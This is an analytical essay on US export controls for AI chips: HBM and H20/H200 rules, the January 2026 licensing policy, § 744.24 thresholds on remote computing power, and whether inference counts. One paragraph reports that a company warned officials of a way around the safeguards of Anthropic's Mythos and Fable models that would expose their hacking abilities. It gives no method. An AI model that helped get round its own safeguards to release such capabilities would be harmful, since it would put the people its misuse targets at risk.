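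The H20 gets its bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Earlier hardware controls had concentrated on processors, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains, but on 2 December 2024 BIS announced a control on HBM as a separate item, 3A090.c. The test divides memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second, by the area of the package or stack, in square millimeters. If the result is above 2, a supplier needs a license to send the memory to Macau or a D:5 country. A typical HBM3 stack provides about 800 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimeters, so its result is nearly 7.

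BIS wrote 3A090.c so that a supplier can't avoid it by attaching HBM to a simple interface chip. But the control does not cover HBM that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. This made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, because a South Korean manufacturer could need a license to sell them HBM, while Nvidia could still ship the same kind of memory to China inside an H20.

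In April 2025 the US government notified Nvidia directly that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government was now restricting a processor because of how fast it moved data, even though its arithmetic speed was within the limits. RTTNews put Nvidia's resulting charge at $5.5 billion.

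Three months later the administration reversed its policy and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and few sales followed.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much faster chip. BIS wrote this into its regulations on 15 January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth figure includes memory outside the chip's package, so a designer can't lower it by moving memory elsewhere on the board.

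BIS appears to have set these limits with existing products in mind. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000.

In its summary of the rule, BIS also limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. That would exclude a new chip designed, like the H20, to fall just under the limits. The operative text does not repeat this condition, so a supplier with such a chip might argue that it qualifies.

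The policy covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Under the January rule, shipments from other countries still faced a presumption of denial, as did exports to a Chinese company's data center outside China. ByteDance, for example, was more likely to get H200s for a data center in Beijing than for one in Johor, Malaysia.

Taiwan's TSMC makes the H200, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before it can export them under this policy. While they are there, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The imports would presumably be subject to a 25 percent tariff that took effect on the same day, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The government collects its share of the sales through this tariff. The route through the United States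 may also have put off some buyers. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* relayed reports that the Chinese government feared hidden vulnerabilities as a result.

The volume cap is looser than "50 percent" might suggest. In the operative text, BIS compares the aggregate TPP exported to China and Macau with the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped for use in the United States. The American total runs from the product's commercial launch to the date of the license application. A supplier that had sold a million H200s to American customers could apply to send half a million to China at once. The cap also doesn't adjust for memory, so doubling a chip's memory bandwidth uses no more of the allowance.

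BIS attached conditions to remote access too. The applicant must list any intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. The recipient must screen out military and weapons end users and companies on the Entity List. BIS wrote that the receiving facility must manage and limit the computing services it offers, "including AI model training and inference". A recipient that rents out the chips must agree not to transfer the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. It also may not give prohibited users remote access to those models.

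These conditions are broader than the chip thresholds because they cover both training and inference and still apply to a trained model after it leaves the hardware. The condition on weights does not apply to a model that was trained elsewhere and only runs on the H200s. The conditions are also hard to enforce because the recipient supplies much of the information about its own users. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but it has limited means of inspecting a data center in China.

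### What reached China

In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the obstacle was mostly on the Chinese side. The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came in August, and most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

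Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But many of the H200s never reached the mainland. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Reuters reported that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Reuters also reported that several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

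On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, confirmed that these shipments had stopped but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The licensing policy remains in place, and the Commerce Department still cites the January rule as the basis for its decisions.

Those decisions became public in November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released normally confidential licensing figures. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the department had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs that suppliers had asked to ship to Chinese companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Even if all were H200s, the slower chip, their combined TPP would be almost 14 billion, more than a thousand times the § 744.24 threshold for foreign data centers.

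### The arguments over selling

The Trump administration defended the H20 in July 2025 by pointing to the chip's limits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Kessler made a similar case for the H200 in January 2026, saying in BIS's press release that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that shutting American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

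Opponents of the H20 sales said Lutnick was judging the chip by the wrong measure. In a July 2025 letter to him, former officials and policy experts, including former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, argued that the H20 was optimized for inference and outperformed the H100 at that task. They added that much of the progress in the newest reasoning models came from inference.

The calculations above support the letter's assessment of the H20 for long replies to a modest number of users, and Lutnick's for training and for services that handle hundreds of short requests at once. Customers can choose work that suits the chip, so the H20 was more useful to China than its TPP suggested.

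The H200 is much harder to defend as a chip mainly for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* describes it as roughly six times more powerful than the H20. That is about right for arithmetic speed, but its memory bandwidth is only 20 percent higher. Moving from the H20 to the H200 therefore helps training far more than it helps a service with few simultaneous users, so the remaining argument for selling the H200 is commercial.

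Beijing's import limits give Huang's argument some support, because the government would have little reason to keep Nvidia's chips out if Chinese companies already preferred domestic ones. But the limits also show that American permission is not enough to keep China dependent on American chips, since Beijing can restrict imports whenever it thinks its own manufacturers need customers.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as military-backed. Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000. Nvidia replied that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. The Pentagon's list does not by itself bar a company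 from receiving exports, and applicants must confirm that the chips are not for military users.

But 150,000 chips is a large number for one company. If they were all H200s, Tencent could train 150 models like the hypothetical one in 88 days or use the chips to serve its customers. The conditions in the January rule would allow either use.

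## Measuring the computing power supplied to a customer

BIS can limit a shipment to Tencent by the number of chips. But if Tencent rents computing power in Malaysia, it never takes delivery of a chip, so BIS uses aggregate total processing performance (TPP) in § 744.24 instead. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a foreign data center gives, or will give, restricted customers access to an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000.

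### Which chips count

Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the covered chips in a group. The covered chips are the processors in entry 3A090 and those inside the computers in entry 4A090. Morrison Foerster also lists the related ".z" entries, which are for products that contain or match a listed chip but that BIS classifies under another heading, such as encryption equipment. The control on high-bandwidth memory, 3A090.c, is not part of § 744.24.

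License applicants already had to calculate aggregate TPP before the new rule. Under the EAR's instructions, they add up the TPP of each integrated circuit (according to a copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026). A server with eight H100s therefore has a TPP of 126,656.

An operator can't lower its total computing power by buying servers built outside the United States. A foreign-made product normally falls outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value, but Morrison Foerster explains that nobody may rely on this allowance if they know of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

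Chips below the limits in 3A090 do not count toward the total. Nvidia's H20 is just below those limits, so a foreign data center could apparently rent ten thousand of them to a Chinese company without a § 744.24 license, even though their combined TPP is about 23.7 million, almost twice the threshold. These chips would be slow for training but good for generating long answers.

### Capacity reserved, available or used

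BIS counts the computing power that restricted customers can use, whether or not they use it. National Law Review quotes the regulation as applying to a data center that "is providing or will provide access to" more than the threshold. Jones Day describes the measure as "accessible computing power", and Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes it as TPP "made available" to these customers. TPP measures theoretical peak performance, so idle hours don't reduce it. If a Chinese company reserves 1,000 H100s and runs them only on weekdays, it still has access to 15.8 million TPP.

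Chips that serve other customers don't count toward the threshold. WilmerHale reads it as applying to the access that restricted companies receive, so an operator with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay below it.

Many cloud customers start machines as they need them, up to a quota, without reserving any in advance. Suppose a Chinese customer has a quota of 1,000 H100s but has never run more than ten at once. The customer has access to 1,000 in the ordinary sense, but the operator could argue that it has provided only ten. The safest course for the operator is to cut the quota, which costs it nothing if the customer wasn't going to use the extra machines.

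### Adding customers together

BIS's language is less clear about several restricted customers in the same data center. In the preamble, BIS refers in one place to computing power supplied to "an entity" and in others to computing power supplied to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same operator, each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, and together they have 14.2 million. The operator needs a license only if BIS adds the three amounts together.

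Law firms differ in how they describe the count of computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track it "per customer group", which suggests a separate total for each company and its affiliates. WilmerHale refers to the access that "companies" receive, which better fits a single combined total.

The rule's purpose gives some support to keeping a separate total for each customer, because three competitors with 300 chips each are unlikely to train a model together. But an operator would find it hard to prove that its customers weren't cooperating. Until BIS clarifies the point, a careful operator should use one total for all its restricted customers.

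Indirect access raises a similar problem. A Singapore company might rent 1,000 H100s and use 200 of them to train a model for a Chinese client. The client receives the computing power of 200 chips, but the data center operator may know only that it has rented out 1,000. The operator would need records from the Singapore company to justify counting only 200.

### Linked data centers

An operator must also add up the computing power that restricted customers can use across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two Malaysian sites, it has 6.3 million TPP at each, and a license is required only if the sites are linked.

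Large cloud companies routinely move work and copy data between sites, so a broad reading of BIS's definition could treat much of a provider's foreign network as one data center. Most connections between the sites would be too slow to train a single model across them, since the chips would have to exchange results constantly. They are fast enough for inference, because one site can forward a user's request to another and wait for the answer. The definition therefore makes more sense as a limit on total computing power than as a test of whether someone could train a large model.

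Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. This would make the total those customers receive easier to document, but wouldn't reduce it.

Two data centers are not linked just because they have the same customer. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten independent operators, for a total of about 120 million TPP, and every operator would be under the threshold. The company would struggle to train one large model on all ten clusters, but it could train ten smaller ones or run a copy of a finished model on each cluster. If it connected the clusters with its own software, BIS might argue that they had become linked, even though the operators might not know about one another.

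### Changes after installation

WilmerHale notes that the license requirement for a change of use applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. A company that buys a second-hand cluster in Johor therefore also has to check the computing power it supplies against the threshold.

The most obvious way for an operator to cross the threshold is to sign a large Chinese tenant, but upgrading an existing customer's chips can also do it. Replacing a Chinese customer's 700 H100s with 700 B200s raises the computing power supplied from 11.1 million TPP to 25.2 million. An operator can also cross the threshold when a customer changes hands. If a Chinese group buys a Singapore startup that rents 1,000 H100s, the startup becomes a restricted customer to which the operator already supplies 15.8 million TPP. Linking two sites could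 have the same effect. A takeover or a new network connection adds no chips, so the operator may not think to check its export obligations.

License exceptions, which are standing permissions to export certain items without applying, cannot be used to avoid this requirement, although National Law Review reports that BIS kept some of them for shipments to the five Southeast Asian and Latin American countries. An operator can give its Chinese customers 757 H100s without a license under this control, but it needs to apply for one to provide a 758th.

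Under the written rules, an application has a reasonable chance because BIS reviews these cases individually. Katten notes that most direct sales to restricted companies still face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get permission to rent a large cluster than to buy one. This advantage might disappear if the company uses more than half of the data center, because BIS would then also apply § 744.23(a)(3).

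### Services that already existed

Section 744.24(b)(3) sets the 17 February 2027 deadline for data centers that already supplied restricted customers with "significant" computing power. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't define "significant" for this purpose but seems to mean the 12 million threshold. Shipments already in transit when the rule came out can go ahead under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

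The deadline is a change from BIS's earlier advice. In June 2026 guidance, BIS told genuine data center operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips if their activities otherwise complied with the EAR, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. An operator that relied on this advice may now need a license to keep running the same machines for the same customer.

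### From TPP to training operations

TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so dividing it by the bit length gives the speed. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. No real training run reaches this peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. If the chips average 40 percent of the peak, the cluster performs 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. Multiplying that rate by the running time in seconds gives the total number of operations.

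| At the threshold, with 40 percent utilization | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Operations in 90 days | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations in a year | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | 386 days | 193 days |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

According to the National Law Review, 758 H100s are enough to exceed the threshold. With 757, a Chinese company could train the hypothetical model from earlier, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, without a § 744.24 license in about 231 days at 16 bits or 116 days at 8 bits. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control model weights, would take impractically long on the same chips.

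Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles the result because TPP gives shorter operations less weight, while a count of training operations weights all operations equally. The gain is smaller in practice because developers usually keep some of the calculation at higher precision so that rounding errors don't spoil the training.

The conversion also depends on the chip. National Law Review gives Nvidia's B300 a TPP of about 54,000, based on its 4-bit speed. By Nvidia's specifications, its 8-bit speed would give a TPP of only 36,000. A customer with 222 B300s is just under the threshold but gets about 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second at peak, a third less than a customer with 757 H100s. Older chips therefore provide more computing power within the limit for a tenant that trains at 8 or 16 bits.

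With the same assumptions and 16-bit arithmetic, the much larger cluster of 36,000 B200s that ByteDance reportedly planned to use in Malaysia would reach 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. If a cluster of that size was already running when the rule took effect, it could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations before the February deadline. BIS might still object that the supplier had needed a license under the 2023 rule.

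### A limit on speed

Aggregate TPP is a rate and doesn't account for duration, so a customer can use 757 H100s indefinitely without exceeding the threshold. In a year at 8 bits, that customer would get about 28 times as many operations as one that rented 10,000 H100s for a single day. The one-day rental would exceed the threshold because it supplies 158 million TPP while it lasts.

A limit on speed still restricts training more than these totals suggest. A developer that spends two years on one run will probably finish with an outdated model, because competitors will have found better methods and bought faster chips. Few companies would choose a run of much more than a year, so for a developer trying to keep up with the frontier, the threshold works roughly like a cap of 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ operations per model at each data center or linked group.

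Inference has no comparable deadline, since a finished model can answer questions from its first day. At 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, 757 H100s could process up to 3 million tokens per second with the hypothetical model, or about 260 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day. This assumes 8-bit arithmetic, 40 percent utilization and enough simultaneous requests to keep the chips busy. Memory bandwidth would lower the figure for long answers, but even a tenth of it would support a substantial commercial service.

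An operator can calculate a direct customer's total processing performance (TPP) without knowing whether the customer is training or running models, since serving users by day and training at night doesn't change the TPP. But the limit that rules out a competitive frontier training run still allows a great deal of inference.

### Is 12 million too low?

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, more than twice the threshold. According to National Law Review, the White House described this as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs". The allowance would have renewed each year, so a customer could have accumulated almost 6,800 H100s over four years. Under § 744.24, the total amount that restricted customers can use at one data center without a license does not increase from year to year.

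The two figures measure different things, though. The old allowance covered chips delivered to a customer, while the new threshold covers only computing power that restricted companies can use remotely. Restricted companies already needed a license for delivered chips under the 2023 rule. WilmerHale expects more companies to exceed the new threshold than would have exceeded the old allowance, but that is far from certain. For example, an Indian data center with 50,000 H100s and no restricted customers would have been well over the old allowance, but its count under § 744.24 is zero.

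For operators that do have Chinese tenants, 12 million TPP is a small amount. The 334 B200s needed to reach it would cost around $23 million at the price implied by the reports about ByteDance's cluster. National Law Review also notes that BIS's May 2025 guidance had directed suppliers' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts. Reaching 12 million TPP with H100s takes 758 chips in 95 servers, which draw about 1 megawatt.

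The method of adding up computing power may cause more trouble than the threshold itself. Morrison Foerster identifies both as key issues for companies to raise in their comments to BIS. Legal 500 describes the practical difficulty of measurement when customers share machines, work moves between connected sites, and intermediaries hide who benefits. An operator may be unable to tell whose work a particular chip was doing at a given time. If BIS counts access rather than use, the operator can rely on contracts and quotas instead. It would still need to know which of its sites count as linked and whether to add its customers' computing power together, and a clearer definition of both would save money.

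The unlimited duration is a good reason for a low threshold. If BIS raised the threshold to 120 million TPP, a Chinese company could reach 10²⁶ operations in about six months at 8 bits without a § 744.24 license. Another reason is that a customer can multiply whatever amount BIS allows by renting from several unlinked data centers. A low threshold also puts only a limited burden on ordinary cloud customers, because only restricted customers' access counts, and BIS can license larger amounts when it sees no danger in them.

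However, 12 million is a high threshold for limiting the running of advanced models. Two H100s have enough memory to hold the hypothetical model at one byte per weight, and a restricted customer can have hundreds of them under that threshold. To stop a restricted customer from running one copy, BIS would need a threshold so low that almost any Chinese business renting AI chips abroad would exceed it.

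If the limit stays at 12 million TPP, its effect will also change as chips improve. The limit allows 757 H100s, but 223 B300s already exceed it, and the next generation of chips will reduce the number again. Companies will find this increasingly inconvenient because even a modest order will require a license. But developers are also learning to train better models with the same number of operations, so the limit could become stricter for cloud companies while allowing their restricted customers to train more capable models each year.

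## Deciding whether running a model counts

If a data center in Malaysia gives a Chinese company access to 1,000 H100s, § 744.24 requires a license whether the company trains a model on them or only runs one to answer customers' questions. It is less clear whether a license is required if the company rents no chips and instead buys answers generated by another company's model.

### What BIS wrote about training and running

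BIS justified the rule mainly as a way to limit training. BIS wrote in its opening summary that the restrictions would undermine restricted companies' ability to use advanced American chips "to train advanced SI models", and it did not mention running those models. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the rule's purpose the same way.

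Further on, BIS broadened this to computing power for training or running advanced models. It was concerned about models that could help develop weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage, steal algorithms or spread disinformation. A model can't do any of these things until someone runs it. BIS's May 2025 statement had discussed only training.

The license requirement does not depend on whether a model is being trained or run. National Law Review lists the elements of § 744.24 as the items, the data center's location, the amount of computing power, the customers and the supplier's knowledge. An operator arguing that inference is exempt would have to add a condition that BIS left out. The exemption for commercial recommender systems also weakens this argument. These systems do much of their work by running a finished model to choose each user's next video or product, so BIS would have had less reason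 to exempt them if inference were already outside the rule.

In guidance released on 1 December, BIS restated the February deadline for existing services and its plan to review requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). An operator whose Chinese tenants only run models faces the same deadline. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that BIS hasn't said what factors it will consider in its review, so the operator can't tell in advance whether BIS will treat it more leniently than one that hosts training.

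### Renting chips to serve customers

Suppose Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to run a model it trained in China. The data center gives Moonshot access to 15.8 million TPP, so the operator or its supplier needs a license, even though Moonshot does no training abroad and anyone can already download the model.

BIS could still separate training from inference when it grants licenses. In January, it attached conditions about remote users to sales of H200s, and it could similarly license a data center to host Moonshot's chatbot on condition that Moonshot trains nothing there. Such a license would help Moonshot much less than a general one, because Moonshot could keep its chatbot running but still lose the clusters it needs for its next model. According to VOA, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases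 could grow from roughly six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

Serving users outside China doesn't exempt a company either, because the rule depends on where the company receiving the computing power, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered. ByteDance reportedly wanted its Malaysian cluster partly for customers outside China, but even a cluster that served only Brazilian users would give ByteDance access to computing power. Conversely, a Japanese game company that rents chips in Thailand to run characters for players in Shanghai is not a restricted customer, and neither are its players, because they are individuals and § 744.24 concerns companies.

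A model's country of origin doesn't matter by itself. If an Indonesian bank downloads Alibaba's Qwen and runs it for its own staff on 2,000 rented H100s, the computing power goes to the bank. The case is different if an Indonesian hosting company runs Qwen under a contract with Alibaba, for Alibaba's own overseas customers. Alibaba doesn't rent the chips, but they do the work that machines it rented would have done. National Law Review explains that the control covers access "to or for" a restricted company, including through an intermediary. BIS would therefore probably treat this computing power as Alibaba's.

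A host that finds its own customers and pays Alibaba a share of the revenue falls between the bank and the contractor. Legal 500 advises operators to ask who "ultimately benefits from the computing activity". That is a sensible question for a compliance officer but too broad for a legal test, because Alibaba would benefit from the payments without having any say over what the chips do. A more reasonable test would be whether Alibaba can direct the work or choose the customers.

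### Models that an intermediary trains

A restricted company can also benefit from a large cluster without using it, by paying someone else to train a model there. BIS addressed this in the preamble when it interpreted the phrase "for an entity". According to Holland & Knight, the license requirement extends to a data center whose customer is not restricted but trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". The requirement applies only if the supplier has reason to know about the customer's activity.

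For example, a Singapore consultancy might rent 1,000 H100s, train a fraud-detection model for a Chinese bank and send the bank the weights. On BIS's reading, the consultancy's work gives the bank indirect access, even though the bank never logs in to the data center. Without that reading, the bank could argue that it received a file and no computing power.

This control partly replaces the one on model weights that BIS removed in the same rule, but it applies to the chips rather than the weights. If the consultancy had trained an identical model in Virginia, § 744.24 would not have applied.

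"Participating in" training could include companies that never change a model's weights. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers during training. A contractor that only runs the grading model is doing inference, but it is also helping to train the other model. If the model being trained is for a Chinese company, the contractor can't safely assume that BIS wouldn't count its work as participating in training.

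The meaning of "providing" is less clear for a model that already exists. Suppose a Malaysian company trained a model for its own use in 2025 and sells a copy of the weights to a Chinese company in 2027. Section 744.24 applies to a data center that "is providing or will provide" computing power to restricted companies, but the data center in this example finished training the model two years before the sale. Copying the weights takes almost no computing power. If BIS thinks this sale matters, it hasn't made clear which chips would need a license or how much computing power to count. A supplier has more reason for concern if it knows that the Malaysian company will use the next shipment of chips to train models for sale in China.

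Open models raise a similar difficulty. A French developer might train a model on a cluster in Sweden and publish the weights, knowing that Chinese companies will download them. The developer has then literally provided those companies with a model. The EAR generally exclude published software, but § 744.24 requires a license for the chips, so that exclusion doesn't clearly solve the problem. BIS can hardly have intended to require a license for every foreign cluster that trains an open model, but a written statement to that effect would help developers.

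### Buying answers through an API

Many companies use AI through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to another company's model and receive answers. The customer never holds the model's weights and doesn't choose which chips run the model. Suppose an American developer runs its model on 20,000 H100s in Malaysia, and a Chinese retailer pays to use the model to answer shoppers' questions.

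The retailer has not rented computing power in the usual sense. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define "remote access" in the rule, but the term generally refers to using the chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity. Each question the retailer sends makes the chips do some arithmetic, but the same chips also process questions from thousands of other customers, often in the same batch, and none of the chips' TPP belongs to the retailer.

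An operator might instead worry about the preamble's phrase "providing SI models", because AI companies often say they provide a model when they mean they let customers use it. BIS also mentioned running models among its reasons for the rule. Jones Day writes that a license is necessary when remote access is used to train or supply models that restricted companies receive, but "supply" is no clearer than "provide".

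The narrower reading, in which a company provides a model only by handing over the weights, fits the rest of the rule better. BIS wrote of "access" to computing power when it meant remote use, and it could have used the same word for models. BIS has also long treated hosted software this way. According to Wiley, it advised in several opinions that no export occurs when foreign users work with software on an American server, as long as they can't download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows that position without entirely overturning it. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects only about a hundred more license applications a year, which seems low if it meant to cover every foreign data center that sells a model's answers to Chinese businesses.

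Even on the broader reading, most API customers would be far below the threshold if BIS counted only the computing power that serves them. By the earlier estimate, 757 H100s could process about 26 billion tokens a day with the hypothetical model, even if memory slowed them to a tenth of their top rate. A retailer that buys a billion tokens a day would therefore reach at most 4 percent of the threshold. The developer would have a problem if BIS counted all 20,000 chips because the retailer can reach any of them, or if it combined a few dozen customers of this size.

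Some API contracts look more like rentals. A developer may reserve a fixed group of chips for one customer. An operator can then calculate the TPP and should probably count it. The customer may also upload its own data and have the developer use it to adjust the model's weights. The developer is then training a model for the customer, even if the new weights never leave the developer's servers. A Chinese company that uploads its own finished model and pays by the token has, in substance, rented the chips.

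The government can also control APIs by sending a company a letter that requires a license. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license before making its Mythos and Fable models available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* relays reports that an American company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards that would expose their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos, and access to Fable returned on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

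The department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on the military-intelligence controls. Mondaq calls it novel to treat a model as a controlled item or access to one as an export. The letters had no TPP threshold and applied to models on American servers, but they bound only Anthropic. They make BIS's old opinions on hosted software a less reliable defense. They also suggest that the department can restrict an API directly, and so has less need to interpret "providing SI models" broadly.

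### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempts one type of use from § 744.24, commercial recommender systems. These tools rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content based on users' behavior, their past transactions or the attributes of the items. Holland & Knight quote BIS's condition that the tool be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this. BIS's reason for the exemption is that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

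That condition limits both what a system is designed for and how it is used. A general-purpose language model is not exempt even when a shop uses it only to rank shoes, because its developer designed it for much more. A purpose-built ranking system loses the exemption if the police also use it to pick out suspicious users. The exemption presumably covers training a recommender as well as running it, since it depends on the system's function.

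The definition also excludes any system designed or used to generate new content, according to WilmerHale. Legal 500 puts it more strictly, writing that the exemption does not extend to systems "incorporating generative models". The difference could matter for a video app that uses a language model to write a short description of each video, which no user sees, and then ranks the videos by these descriptions. The app outputs only a ranking, but it incorporates a generative model.

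The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS online to use the exemption. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that other license requirements may still apply. For example, a supplier that ships chips to a Singapore-owned data center in Malaysia still needs the destination license. If a Chinese video company uses most of the data center, even just to rank videos, BIS might also require a license under its reading of § 744.23(a)(3).

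Now suppose that this company has 3,000 H100s in Malaysia, with a combined 47.5 million TPP, and uses them both to rank videos and to write captions. Writing captions creates new text, so the exemption is unlikely to cover it. The result under § 744.24 depends on how the company divides the work:

| Arrangement | Likely result |
|---|---|
| One model ranks videos and writes captions | License needed, because the system generates content |
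| Two separate programs share all 3,000 chips | License needed, because the chips do not serve the recommender exclusively |
| 2,600 chips only rank videos and 400 only write captions | Unclear |
| All 3,000 chips only rank videos, and the company writes captions in China | No license needed if the supplier reports the arrangement |

In the unclear case, the 400 caption-writing chips have 6.3 million TPP, about half the threshold. If BIS leaves the exempt chips out of the count, the operator needs no license. Holland & Knight describes the exemption as applying to computing power provided exclusively for recommenders, which supports counting the two groups separately. WilmerHale describes it as applying when the data center provides computing power only for a recommender, which suggests that the operator could lose the whole exemption by writing captions there. Until BIS settles this, writing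 the captions elsewhere is safer.

The operator also has to maintain this division over time. Demand for recommendations falls at night, so an engineer might reasonably use the idle ranking chips for captions. Those chips would then no longer be used exclusively for the recommender, and the operator could need a license for the change of use.

### Whether inference should count

The commercial argument for exempting inference starts from BIS's press release, in which BIS said the United States was committed to promoting American technology abroad "for legitimate commercial purposes". Running a Chinese retailer's chatbot for shoppers in Jakarta seems to be such a purpose, and the hosting fees pay for American chips. If the data center's operator turns the retailer away, the retailer may run the chatbot on Huawei's chips instead.

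The rule can also do little to limit the use of Chinese models, which is already widespread. According to National Law Review, they accounted for roughly 61 percent of the tokens processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Anyone can download the leading Chinese models, so if a Chinese developer can't serve its model on rented American chips, a company from another country can. The rule therefore mostly changes which company gets paid for running the model. Its supporters might welcome that, since a developer that earns less abroad has less to spend on its next model.

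Exempting inference might also add little risk. Once a model is trained, the Chinese military can run it in China, where two H100s are enough for one copy of the hypothetical model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote computing would have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If the rule helps mainly by slowing those runs, restricting chatbots loses American companies business for a smaller gain.

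This argument is much weaker for thousands of copies of a model than for a few, because most of the harms that BIS listed grow with the amount of inference. One copy can look for weaknesses in a few networks at a time, while thousands of copies working as agents can search a whole country's networks. The military might keep its secrets off foreign machines, but a hacking group could prefer to use those machines because its attacks wouldn't appear to come from China.

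Inference can also speed up training. A developer can use copies of its current model to write code, plan experiments and analyze the results for the next one. Because all of this is inference, exempting inference would let a developer that could not rent a cluster for the final training run still do much of the research.

Companies can also switch chips between training and inference. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. If BIS exempted inference, a Chinese company could move its chatbot to Malaysia and train models on the Nvidia chips freed at home. This would help less if its chips at home came from Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough capacity for training.

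The possibility of such a swap is a good reason not to exempt all inference. BIS could address much of the commercial objection by licensing clusters of a stated size for a named service and refusing large ones whose purpose the customer won't explain. Operators would need published criteria to plan around and some way to show that a customer licensed to run a chatbot was not using the cluster to train the next version.

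## Counting the operations in a training run

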